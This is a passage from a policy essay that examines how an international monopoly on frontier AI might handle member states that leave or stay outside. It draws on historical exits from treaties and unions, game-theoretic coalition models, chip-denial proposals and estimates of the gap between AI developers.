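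The other members also had commercial reasons to help. The French state company EDF owns Britain's working nuclear power stations, and Urenco, which enriches uranium, has plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. In November 2025 the two companies signed a 15-year contract, worth several billion euros, to enrich uranium for EDF's power stations in France and Britain (Tracey, 2025, *Urenco signs uranium deal with EDF*). According to RIA Novosti, Britain was the EU's largest foreign supplier of uranium in the first eleven months of that year, with sales of about €840 million, roughly a third of the EU's uranium imports.

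The members of an AI monopoly could expect a similarly calm departure from a friendly state that gained no dangerous capability by leaving. The comparison would not hold for a state that left to train frontier AI, even if it were an ally. Euratom could let Britain go partly because it had never tried to stop Britain from having nuclear weapons.

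## Exit from the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Nations

Britain's exit from Euratom largely followed the written procedure, but exits from larger unions have often departed from the founding text. The United States Constitution has no exit clause, and the eleven states that tried to secede in 1860 and 1861 lost the Civil War. The Soviet constitution gave every republic a right to secede, but the Baltic republics left in 1991 without following the secession procedure. The United Nations Charter has no exit clause either, but the other members let Indonesia leave in 1965 and return the next year.

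### The perpetual union that eleven states replaced

The thirteen American states first united under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781. The Articles declared the union "perpetual" and required every state legislature to approve any change. The Constitution of 1787, however, needed ratification by only nine states. Eleven had ratified it when George Washington became president in 1789, so the new union replaced the old one without the consent of North Carolina and Rhode Island.

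Rhode Island stayed out of the new union for more than a year. In May 1790 the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it, and later that month Rhode Island ratified the Constitution by a margin of two votes. The other states had no legal authority over Rhode Island, but they could do it serious economic harm.

The U.S. Constitution does not call the union perpetual. Its preamble gives "a more perfect Union" as one of its aims, and the text neither permits nor forbids secession.

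### Compact theory and Lincoln's answer

Abraham Lincoln, who opposed the spread of slavery, won the presidency in November 1860. South Carolina seceded in December, and six more slave states followed before Lincoln took office. They left mainly to protect slavery, but they also made a legal argument, known as compact theory, that the Constitution was an agreement between sovereign states and that each could withdraw if it decided the others had broken it. South Carolina complained that northern states had broken it by refusing to return people who had escaped from slavery.

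Under compact theory, every state would have an unwritten right to withdraw, similar to the NPT's withdrawal clause but with no notice period. Modern treaty law is more restrictive. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party seriously breaches a treaty, the others can end it only if they all agree, although a party harmed by the breach may sometimes suspend its own obligations.

Lincoln replied in his *First Inaugural Address* on 4 March 1861 that perpetuity "is implied, if not expressed, in the fundamental law of all national governments", and claimed as evidence that no proper government had ever provided for its own termination. He then argued that even if the United States were only a contract between states, as his opponents held, one party could break the contract but could not lawfully end it without the consent of the rest.

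The argument from contract is better than the argument from perpetuity. It matches the ordinary rule for treaties without an exit clause, and it does not depend on what kind of body the United States was. The argument from perpetuity is incomplete because a government can survive losing a province. South Carolina wanted to leave the United States, not to end it, so the absence of termination clauses from other constitutions proves little about secession. A missing exit clause may also mean only that the drafters avoided a subject that could have prevented ratification.

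Lincoln reasoned that the United States was perpetual because it was a government. The sovereignty objection to an AI monopoly relies on the converse, that a body whose members are forbidden to leave is a government. Even if Lincoln was right, the converse does not follow, since organisations other than governments might also be perpetual.

### *Texas v. White*

The Supreme Court ruled on secession in 1869, four years after the Civil War ended, in a dispute over government bonds. In January 1865, the military board of Confederate Texas had agreed to trade state-held bonds to two men, George White and John Chiles, for medicines and tools for preparing cotton. Texas later sued in the Supreme Court to recover the bonds. Only a state of the Union could bring such a case there directly, and Chiles argued that Texas had lost that right by seceding. The Court therefore had to decide whether Texas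 had ever left the Union before it could decide who owned the bonds.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas v. White*, Chief Justice Salmon Chase held that Texas had never left the Union. He reasoned that the Articles of Confederation had made the union perpetual and the Constitution had made it more perfect, so Texas had entered "an indissoluble relation" when it joined in 1845. Its ordinance of secession was "absolutely null", even though its voters had approved it by 34,794 to 11,235. Chase said a state could leave only "through revolution, or through consent of the States".

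Chase did not explain what he meant by consent or revolution. Consent might require a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must ratify, or an act of Congress might be enough. Revolution is presumably a way out only for rebels who win, because no American court could give orders to the state they had founded. By including revolution, Chase conceded that a successful war could end a membership that the law treated as permanent.

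Chase's reasoning was thin for such an important ruling. He relied on the word "perpetual" in the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution had replaced and which Texas, an independent republic until 1845, had never joined. He also argued that if Texas had become a foreign country, the war to suppress a rebellion must have become a war of conquest. That would have embarrassed the federal government, but it is not evidence that Texas was still a state.

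Justice Robert Grier dissented. He wrote that, given the history of the previous eight years, he could not "discover the State of Texas as one of these United States", according to a copy of the opinions at Princeton. Texas had fought the United States, and in 1869 it was under military command and had no members in Congress. The majority answered that a state's rights could lapse during a rebellion while its obligations continued. The Security Council later put North Korea in a similar position by holding it to a treaty member's duties, whatever its actual status.

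Texas also left the United States in practice before it had finished seceding under its own procedure. A convention adopted an ordinance of secession on 1 February 1861 and sent commissioners to the local federal commander. By 18 February he had agreed to withdraw his troops and hand over the forts and most other public property. Voters did not approve secession until 23 February. A member of an AI monopoly could likewise seize the data centres on its territory before announcing its departure, which would make a notice period useless.

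### A right to secede, with conditions

Soviet constitutions had given the republics a right to secede since 1924, a counterexample to Lincoln's claim that no government's basic law had ever provided for its own termination. The right posed little risk to Moscow, since the Communist Party controlled every republic and no procedure for leaving existed. By 1990 the party was losing control. Lithuania declared independence on 11 March, and on 3 April the Soviet legislature passed a law setting out how a republic could secede.

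The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Toughen Secession Rules* (1990) reported that Baltic representatives rejected the law at once. The text, which appears in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Law on Secession from the USSR* (1990), gives a republic that wanted to leave several chances to fail:

| Stage | What the republic needed | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum, 6 to 9 months after the decision to raise the question | Votes from two-thirds of all eligible residents | Too few votes, after which it could not try again for 10 years |
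| Transition of up to 5 years | Settlement of borders, property, debts and military sites | A dispute that nobody resolved |
| Repeat referendum in the last year, if a tenth of voters demanded it | Two-thirds of all eligible residents again | Too few votes, which would cancel the whole process |
| Final session of the Congress of People's Deputies | A decision that the process was complete | No such decision |

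The referendum rule in effect counted people who stayed at home as votes against leaving. If 80% of eligible residents voted, about 83% of those voters had to support independence. If turnout was below two-thirds, the referendum would fail even if every voter supported independence. Autonomous regions inside the republic would also vote separately and could choose to remain in the Soviet Union, so a republic might lose part of its territory by leaving.

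Soviet law would have remained in force throughout the transition, and the republic would have had to pay to resettle citizens who chose to move away. Its exit would have taken effect only when the Congress, the highest Soviet legislature, decided that the settlement was complete. A majority in the Congress could therefore have delayed a republic's exit for years without denying its right to leave.

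If the MIRI draft of an AI treaty included a similar rule, a member could leave only after the others had certified that it could no longer build dangerous AI. This would close an obvious gap, but it would also give the remaining members the power that the Congress had. A state that doubted their good faith would have little reason to begin the procedure.

### How the Baltic states left

The Baltic governments thought the law did not apply to them because their states had never lawfully joined the Soviet Union and so did not need permission to leave. The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, after a secret agreement with Nazi Germany that the Congress itself had declared void in December 1989. The Baltic governments therefore called their declarations a restoration of independence, not secession.

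Moscow tried to force Lithuania back into the Soviet Union. In April 1990 it cut off most of the republic's oil and gas, and after about ten weeks Lithuania agreed to suspend its declaration of independence in return for talks, which achieved little. In January 1991 Soviet troops stormed the television tower in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, and 14 civilians died. Lithuania's government stayed in office, and international criticism of Moscow grew.

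Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia held votes on independence in February and March 1991, outside the Soviet procedure. In Lithuania, about three-quarters of all eligible residents voted in favour. In Estonia and Latvia, roughly three in four of those who voted chose independence, but they made up slightly under two-thirds of eligible residents. Under the 1990 Soviet secession law, both of these votes would have narrowly failed, and the two republics would have had to wait until 2001 to try again.

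In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials attempted a coup against President Mikhail Gorbachev, but it collapsed within three days. Estonia and Latvia declared full independence during the coup. Boris Yeltsin, who led the Russian republic and had defeated the plotters, recognised them within days. On 5 September the Soviet Congress voted 1,682 to 43 to reorganise the central government for a transition period, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Text of Law Approved on Soviet Powers* (1991). The next day a new council of Gorbachev and the republics' leaders recognised all three Baltic states. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December.

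The breakup also left three former republics with nuclear weapons. Ukraine had the third-largest arsenal in the world on its territory, but Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Ukraine handed over the last warheads in 1996, after Russia, the United States and Britain had promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. Hardware locks on AI chips would be meant to put any state that withdrew in a position like Ukraine's, with chips it could not immediately use. The locks would allow time to negotiate an agreement on the chips, but the departing state would have to trust whatever assurances it received in exchange.

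### The San Francisco statement

The League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, let members leave on two years' notice, and Japan, Germany and Italy did so in the 1930s. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the founders of the United Nations left a withdrawal clause out of the Charter. They also rejected Uruguay's proposal to ban withdrawal, partly because some governments might have struggled to get a permanent commitment ratified.

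They adopted a statement instead. It called continued cooperation the highest duty of members but accepted that the organisation would not force a state to stay if exceptional circumstances made it feel obliged to leave. A state could justify leaving if the United Nations proved unable to keep the peace. It would also not have to stay if an amendment it had opposed and could not accept changed its rights and obligations. The MIRI draft would not give members this protection.

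Governments were inconsistent about what they had agreed. The Soviet Union described withdrawal as an attribute of state sovereignty, but its representative on a subcommittee had joined a unanimous opinion that members should have no right to leave. Schwelb (1967), in *Withdrawal from the United Nations the Indonesian Intermezzo*, traces these changes of position and the disagreement among lawyers that followed. Some treated the statement as part of the organisation's own law. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen disagreed, and Schwelb notes in Kelsen's favour that states accept the Charter's obligations when they join and arguably cannot drop them unilaterally.

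The lawyers who accepted a limited right to leave seem to have had the better case, because the parties had recorded their intention to allow withdrawal, and intention is one of the tests in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention.

### Indonesia leaves and returns

Indonesia was the first member to test the statement. Its president, Sukarno, was waging a low-level armed campaign against the new state of Malaysia, and he objected when Malaysia took a seat on the Security Council. His foreign minister, Subandrio (1965), wrote in a letter of 20 January 1965 that Indonesia had decided to withdraw "at this stage and under the present circumstances". He added that Indonesia still upheld the Charter's principles but could pursue them outside the organisation.

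Neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly took formal action. The Secretary-General, U Thant, consulted the members and replied that he had noted the decision and hoped Indonesia would in time "resume full co-operation". On 1 March his staff took down the Indonesian flag and nameplate. They stopped listing Indonesia as a member, and the Assembly stopped charging it dues.

Indonesia had insisted that its decision to leave the United Nations was irreversible, according to Rappler. But the army commander, Suharto, took power from Sukarno in March 1966 and ended the campaign against Malaysia that summer. On 19 September the government telegraphed that it would "resume full co-operation", repeating U Thant's phrase. Three days later, the United Nations' lawyers wrote in a memorandum that Indonesia apparently regarded its absence as a pause in cooperation rather than a withdrawal, and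 that nothing the organisation had done ruled out that view. If the members agreed, U Thant would negotiate a payment for the period of Indonesia's absence.

The members agreed, and on 28 September the Assembly took note of the decision and its president invited the Indonesian delegates to sit down, according to the United Nations' *Indonesia*. A new applicant would have needed a recommendation from the Security Council, where any permanent member could have vetoed it. Demonstrators in the chamber shouted "No seat for murderers", according to Papers Past's *Protest At U.N. As Indonesia Rejoins*, because the Indonesian army and its allies had killed hundreds of thousands of people in the previous year. Schwelb mentions press reports that some delegations had also objected at first, though the official records contain no objections.

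The arrangement required some pretence, since the United Nations had treated Indonesia as a non-member for 19 months. Subandrio's vague wording helped, as did the lack of any ruling on it. The members of an AI monopoly could readmit a state as easily only if it had not trained a forbidden model while it was out.

### Claims on non-members

The United Nations Charter can still affect a state outside the organisation. Article 2(6) directs the United Nations to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles as far as international peace and security require. The duty falls on the United Nations rather than on non-members, but it makes clear that members may act against a state that never accepted the Charter.

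United Nations members used force against a non-member in June 1950, after North Korea, which did not join until 1991, invaded South Korea. The Security Council called on North Korea to withdraw and, when it refused, recommended that members help defend the South. The Council could pass these resolutions because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. An American-led force then fought North Korea for three years. Because the members were resisting an invasion, they could also have justified the war as collective self-defence, which would be harder to claim against an AI holdout.

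The Security Council has usually asked less of states outside the UN. Article 25 requires UN members to carry out the Council's binding decisions, but when the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, it addressed "all States", including non-members. Switzerland, which did not join the UN until 2002, applied the embargo while maintaining that it did so by choice, and this legal position did not make the embargo less effective.

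### What the other members were willing to do

Lincoln's predecessor, James Buchanan, told Congress in December 1860 that secession was unlawful but that the federal government had no power to force a state to remain. Lincoln went to war under the same Constitution. He could expect to win because the states that stayed had about 22 million people and the Confederacy had about 9 million, more than a third of them enslaved. The Supreme Court's 1869 ruling against secession followed from his decision and the Union army's victory.

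The Soviet government had a much larger advantage over Lithuania and had already used troops there. But after the coup failed, the officials most willing to use force were in prison or out of office, and Yeltsin's government wanted the Baltic states to go. Indonesia's exit did little harm to the United Nations, which had no army to prevent it, and Indonesia's return depended on a change of power in Jakarta.

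The founding texts still had some influence. The Soviet right to secede made it awkward for Moscow to deny that a republic could leave, and the San Francisco statement gave the United Nations a respectable reason not to contest Subandrio's letter. A written procedure probably helps most when both sides would rather settle the terms than fight, as Britain and its partners did under Article 50. The hardest case for any clause would be a strong member that left an AI monopoly to build its own frontier system, because it would have the most reason to ignore the other members' terms just when they had the most reason to stop it. It would also have to guess whether they would act, which can change with one election, as it did in the United States when Lincoln succeeded Buchanan.

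## When a monopoly can tolerate exit and outsiders

A member's departure can end some arrangements but barely affect others. States have left or tried to leave every arrangement in this table except the 1946 atomic plan, which never took effect. Most of these states kept what they needed to act independently.

| Arrangement | Exit on paper | What the leaver kept | Treatment of outsiders | Outcome |
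|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic plan of 1946 | No provision | Any plants it seized | No policy | Never created |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months' notice, with reasons | Reactor, plutonium plant and fuel rods (North Korea) | Export controls and sanctions, with an exemption for India | Survives |
| Intelsat | 3 months' notice | Its capital, but no satellites | Service at the same prices | Lost its near-monopoly; privatised in 2001 |
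| Euratom | None until 2009, then up to 2 years' notice | Reactors, fuel plants and plutonium (Britain) | Trade under separate agreements | Survives |
| United States | No provision | Nothing, after losing a war (Confederate states) | Threat of a trade ban (Rhode Island) | Survives |
| Soviet Union | Right to secede, with strict conditions from 1990 | Their whole territory (Baltic states) | No comparable policy | Dissolved in 1991 |
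| United Nations | No provision, but a statement accepting exceptional exits | Everything (Indonesia) | Action against threats to peace | Survives |
| Mine-ban convention | 6 months' notice | Freedom to make mines again (five European states) | Persuasion | Survives |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 6 months' notice after extraordinary events | Missile-defence industry (United States) | No policy | Ended in 2002 |
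| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 6 months' notice after extraordinary events | Missile industry (United States) | No policy | Ended in 2019 |

The NPT, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty had almost the same clause allowing withdrawal over extraordinary events, so the wording of the clause does not explain which of them survived. The NPT outlived North Korea's departure. The ABM and INF treaties ended when the United States left, because those two treaties mainly limited the United States and Russia. An AI monopoly with 150 members could still depend on two of them in the same way.

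### What makes an exit tolerable

Members can tolerate a departure more easily if they can respond before the leaver has built what the agreement forbade. Suppose the leaver's breakout time is eight months. If the other members need two months to notice that the leaver has started, three to agree on a response and two to carry it out, they have a month to spare. If they take five months to agree instead of three, they are a month late.

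A notice period adds to this time only if the leaving state obeys it. A state may act sooner, as Texas did when it took over federal forts before its voters had approved secession. Breakout time can also shrink while the treaty stays the same. Finke warns that construction could speed up if the smallest data centre capable of a forbidden training run became easier to build, so even a well-chosen notice period would need regular review.

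An arrangement can also tolerate exit and outsiders more easily if one outsider's success does not defeat its purpose. Rival satellites took customers from Intelsat but did not stop its satellites from working, and the NPT still restrains most of its members although nine states have nuclear weapons. A monopoly on frontier AI, by contrast, ends as soon as anyone else builds frontier AI.

A member that leaves cannot hand back everything it takes, such as its engineers' knowledge or hidden copies of a model. A monopoly could limit this loss by sharing less from the start, as MAGIC would, but members that learn little and receive few chips have less reason to stay.

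Which member leaves may matter most. The strongest member usually has the shortest breakout time, and the others have the least power to punish it. Exit terms that constrain only weak members therefore guard against the least harmful departures.

### How many members a treaty can hold

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem in environmental treaties, where each country benefits when others cut pollution but would rather not pay for its own cuts. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) looked for treaties that could last without outside enforcement. Such a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that stable treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

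The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a version of the model that makes the reason clear. Identical countries reduce pollution, and each receives

*wQ* − *cq*²/2

where *Q* is the total reduction by all countries, *q* is the country's own reduction, *w* is the value to it of each unit, and *c* determines how quickly its costs rise. A country that considers only itself reduces pollution by *w*/*c*. If *k* countries form a treaty to maximise their combined benefit, each reduces pollution by *kw*/*c*, because it now counts the benefit to all *k* members.

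When a member leaves, its own reduction falls to *w*/*c*, and each remaining member's falls to (*k* − 1)*w*/*c*. The leaver saves (*k*² − 1)*w*²/2*c* in costs. It loses 2(*k* − 1)*w*²/*c* in benefits, half because it does less itself and half because the others do less. It therefore stays only if

(*k*² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(*k* − 1)

which is true for two or three members but not for four or more. The FAO gives an example with ten countries:

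| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

In a four-member treaty, each member receives 5,600 but could receive 6,200 by leaving while the other three stay. In a three-member treaty, a member would receive 4,600 whether it stayed or left, so it has no reason to leave. If all ten joined, each would receive 20,000, but any one could receive 32,600 by leaving.

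Real treaties are often much larger, and nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reviews several explanations for the difference. In one, the remaining members respond to a departure by signing only a short agreement, hoping the leaver will soon return. Countries then invest less in clean technology, because those that have already invested get worse terms in the next negotiation. This also hurts the leaver, so a country may prefer to stay. Countries may also stay because they fear that others would follow them out. The FAO reports that a stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them, depending on the assumptions about costs and benefits.

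A threat to punish exit severely would be more believable from an AI monopoly than from the treaties in the model. When one country leaves a large environmental treaty, the others lose little, so they have no reason to punish it severely. The members of an AI monopoly would lose a great deal if a capable state left. Only a few states could build frontier AI at first, so the members would also have fewer potential leavers to worry about.

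A country that leaves a climate treaty benefits if the others carry on without it, but a state that leaves an AI monopoly may be trying to overtake the others. If they respond by racing, they punish themselves as well as the state that left. An AI monopoly also needs more than stability. A treaty of three countries with seven outsiders is stable in the model, but an AI monopoly would have failed if even one outsider could build frontier AI.

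The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, made staying outside less attractive. India at first refused to join and planned to make more of the chemicals. It joined in 1992 because it could not trade in them with members and because members promised to help pay for the phase-out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Members could offer India substitutes for the chemicals it wanted to make, but the members of an AI monopoly could offer a holdout a substitute only by giving it access to their own models.

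### A member's decision in invented numbers

The choice facing one member of an AI monopoly can be written as a single condition. It stays if

*b* ≥ *pW* − *qC*

Here *b* is a member state's benefit from staying, and *W* is the value to it of having its own frontier system. If it leaves, *p* is its chance of building that system, *q* is the chance that the others stop it, and *C* is its loss if they do.

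In an example with invented numbers, staying is worth 10 to a state, a rival system would be worth 100, and being stopped would be worth −50. If the state has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of being stopped, leaving is worth 30 − 35 = −5, so it stays. If its chance of success rises to 60% and the chance of being stopped falls to 40%, leaving is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so it leaves.

A state can also decide to leave without any change in its own programme. If frontier systems become twice as valuable, *W* rises to 200. At the original 30% and 70%, leaving is worth 60 − 35 = 25, so the state leaves. A monopoly would make this more likely if its own progress showed how valuable AI can be.

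The formula relies on the state's own estimates, which may be wrong. A government that overrates its engineers might leave even though it is likely to fail, and the monopoly would still have to deal with the attempt. The formula also ignores the danger a new system poses to the state that builds it. If a government believed that its own system might cause a catastrophe, *W* would fall sharply and could become negative.

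### Four policies and their costs

Members can try to change each term. Starting from the state that would leave, with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, each policy in the table would be just enough on its own to keep it in:

| Policy | Term it changes | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits | Higher *b* | From 10 to 40 |
| Chip denial | Lower *p* | From 0.6 to 0.3 |
| Removal of equipment | Lower *p*, and higher *q* because rebuilding takes time | *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 and *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 |
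| Force | Higher *C* or *q* | *C* from 50 to 125 |

Smaller changes can also combine to keep the state from leaving. With *b* = 20, *p* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.55, leaving is worth 17.5, so the state stays.

Shared benefits are the gentlest policy, but they have to grow as AI becomes more valuable. If *W* doubled to 200 for the same state, *b* would have to reach 100. The main objection is that some benefits also raise *p*, since chips or technical training that encourage a member to stay also prepare it to leave. Members could share money or access to finished models instead, though a government that wanted its own industry might value these less. Benefits for outsiders in good standing, as in MacAskill's draft, also reduce what a state loses by leaving if it can qualify for them.

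A state whose equipment was removed when it left would lose data centres that it also used for ordinary business, and a state that expected this might never join. The main objection to removing equipment, as with the MIRI draft, is that it needs the departing state's cooperation.

Force can raise both the chance and the cost of being stopped, but it may also harm the states that use it. An attack could kill people, start a wider war and make compliant members fear being attacked next. Threats of force are also least credible against the strongest states. If a nuclear power put the chance of being stopped at 5%, then even with *C* at 500 and *p* at 0.6, leaving would be worth 60 − 25 = 35, so it would still leave.

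### Chip denial through a Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes organising chip denial through a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless it complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that later complied could buy chips again. A monopoly could use the same method against states that leave or refuse to join, although the proposal itself would not create a monopoly, because companies in any compliant state could train frontier AI.

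The agreement would need active support from only a few supplier countries, because the important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips each depend on a single company, while each item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The controls also would not affect most trade, since the controlled chips are only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

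Belfield would begin with a registry of advanced chips, which might need reports from only six companies. Random audits would check that the chips were at their registered locations. Later chips could limit how fast they exchange data, which would prevent owners from connecting them into a large training cluster. Members could sell these chips to a state they only partly trusted, so it could run AI services without gaining the hardware for a breakout.

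He argues that states cannot easily stockpile advanced chips because new generations make old ones obsolete within years or even months. This argument is good while companies compete to advance the frontier, but it is weaker under a monopoly that pauses development, because an outsider would not have to keep pace with anyone. It could keep its old chips running and wait for better algorithms to make them sufficient. The chips would eventually wear out, but they might last long enough for one forbidden training run.

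Denying chips to excluded states would cost the suppliers sales and give those states a reason to smuggle chips, design more efficient algorithms or build their own chip industries. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and that an independent supply chain was years if not decades away. A delay of some years would help a monopoly meant to last indefinitely, but it would not be enough.

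Another objection is that the agreement would divide states into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those that are not, as critics say of the NPT. Belfield expects that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this. China might see the agreement as hostile, although he points out that it would offer China a way to regain access, which the export controls of the time did not. A monopoly would probably cause more resentment, because even a fully compliant state would not gain the right to train its own frontier systems.

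### Five exits caused by one outsider

Outsiders can harm an agreement even if they never build what it forbids, because members may leave in response to them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the convention banning anti-personnel mines. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

According to ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states joined the antipersonnel land mine treaty between 2003 and 2012, although Russia, China and the United States had all stayed outside. They began to reconsider only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the Polish and Baltic defence ministers jointly recommended leaving because security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated", as ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty* reported.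 Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April.

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the departures of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The five states gave six months' notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December. Finland left on 10 January 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*, and Poland on 20 February.

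The formula can represent this as a fall in *b*. Suppose an outsider becomes so threatening that staying in the agreement is worth −10 instead of 10. The imaginary member with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.7 now leaves, because leaving is worth −5, which is better than −10. Its abilities and the punishment it faces are unchanged, and only the value of membership has fallen.

The leavers had less left to build on than a departing AI developer might. Sandboxx reports that Poland had destroyed all its anti-personnel mines by 2016. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to begin new production after leaving. Destroying the old stock protected Poland's neighbours only for as long as Poland would need to make new mines, which are simple to produce. Removing an AI leaver's chips would similarly protect others only until it could replace them.

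The convention also shows the weakness of forbidding exit in an emergency. Members cannot leave during an armed conflict, so Ukraine could not withdraw even though it had the strongest security reason to do so. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention. The other members replied that the convention does not allow suspension, but they had no practical way to make Ukraine comply. A state in a similar crisis over AI would probably also put its own defence ahead of a ban on leaving.

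At their meeting in December 2025, the remaining members expressed regret over the exits and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, wanted stronger language. No one penalized the states that left. Norway stayed even though, like Finland, it borders Russia. The convention continues because each member's restraint still protects people, regardless of what Finland does.

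The members of an AI monopoly could not expect the departures to stop at five, because a frontier system built by an outsider could threaten every member at once, whereas Russia's army mainly threatens the states near it. Every member capable of developing AI would then have the same reason to leave, and each might want to leave before the others.

### How little two exits cost the United States

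The United States has twice left a major arms treaty with Russia in this century without facing sanctions. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the country would leave the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. He argued that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with missiles. These threats came from outside the treaty, whose only other party was Russia.

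The treaty ended six months later, in June 2002, and within days the United States began building a missile-defence site in Alaska. President Vladimir Putin had called the decision to withdraw a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May, he and Bush had signed another treaty to reduce deployed nuclear warheads. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia did abandon START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never entered into force.

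The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had built many missiles of the banned kind. The United States left on 2 August and 16 days later tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. It could move so quickly because the treaty had not banned early research and the country already had the necessary industry. Finke's limit on AI training would similarly leave members free to prepare.

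NATO allies supported the American withdrawal, and Russia could not impose a serious economic penalty on the United States. Both exits may still have harmed the United States later. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. But a government deciding whether to leave may give little weight to weapons that a rival will not present for another 16 years.

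For a great power, then, *qC* may be close to zero. The imaginary member with a 30% chance of success stayed only because it expected punishment. Without that expectation, leaving is worth 30 and staying is worth 10. Members could try to keep a great power in by raising *b*, but the great power might ask for terms that gave it control of the monopoly, which the United States would largely have in MacAskill's draft.

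### How much warning a monopoly would have

Current gaps between AI developers give a rough idea of the time available. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). The two figures are compatible because a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

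Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. On cyber skills the gap was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

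No treaty could recall open-weight models from everyone who has downloaded them. If a monopoly began today, any holdout with enough chips to run and improve such a model could start only some months behind the frontier. Members would therefore have to measure their lead against the best model already in circulation, rather than against what the holdout had built itself.

The average gap of seven months measures how far a follower trails while both sides are racing. Breakout time is different, because it measures how long a state would need to resume work after dismantling its programme. But the gap does suggest how long a monopoly could pause before a rival of China's present strength caught up, if the rival continued at its usual pace. The monopoly would have seven months with the average gap, and four with the smallest gap since 2023. The 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft is longer than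 both, but it would help only if the departing state stopped work while it was still bound.

The warning time could be longer than these estimates suggest. Followers now learn from published research, use the leaders' products and buy advanced chips when they can. A secretive monopoly that controlled chip exports would make all of this harder. The warning time could also be shorter, because Epoch AI compares only models that it can test, and a state planning to leave would have good reason to hide its best one. A state that stole the monopoly's weights might need almost no time to catch up.

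Chip denial might also delay an outsider less than it appears to. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which was released in January 2026 and scored about 148 on the general index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and may have taken 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly eleven times as much. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and Moonshot could learn from American work in ways an isolated state could not. Still, the comparison suggests an outsider with a tenth of the leader's computing power might be months behind instead of years.

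By these estimates, the monopoly would have between a few months and a year of warning about a strong rival, and probably much longer for a state without chips. The Security Council spent three months on North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 without agreeing on a statement. The members of an AI monopoly would therefore have to agree on their response before anyone left, for example that chip exports would stop automatically once a state gave notice. That would save time but leave the members less discretion, and a state that had given notice only to bargain might find it harder to turn back.

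### Doing without a monopoly

If a monopoly cannot keep its strongest members, governments might do better not to depend on one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a model he calls open global investment, in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and investors and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Any one foreign country might own up to 20% of a company. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign owners to sell.

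Exit would matter much less under this model. An unhappy government could sell its shares, and the companies would continue without it. An outsider that built its own frontier system would be one more competitor, which might lower the value of the shares but would not end the arrangement. A shareholder could even run a rival programme. The model raises *b* for states that take part without requiring them to give up the chance of building *W*.

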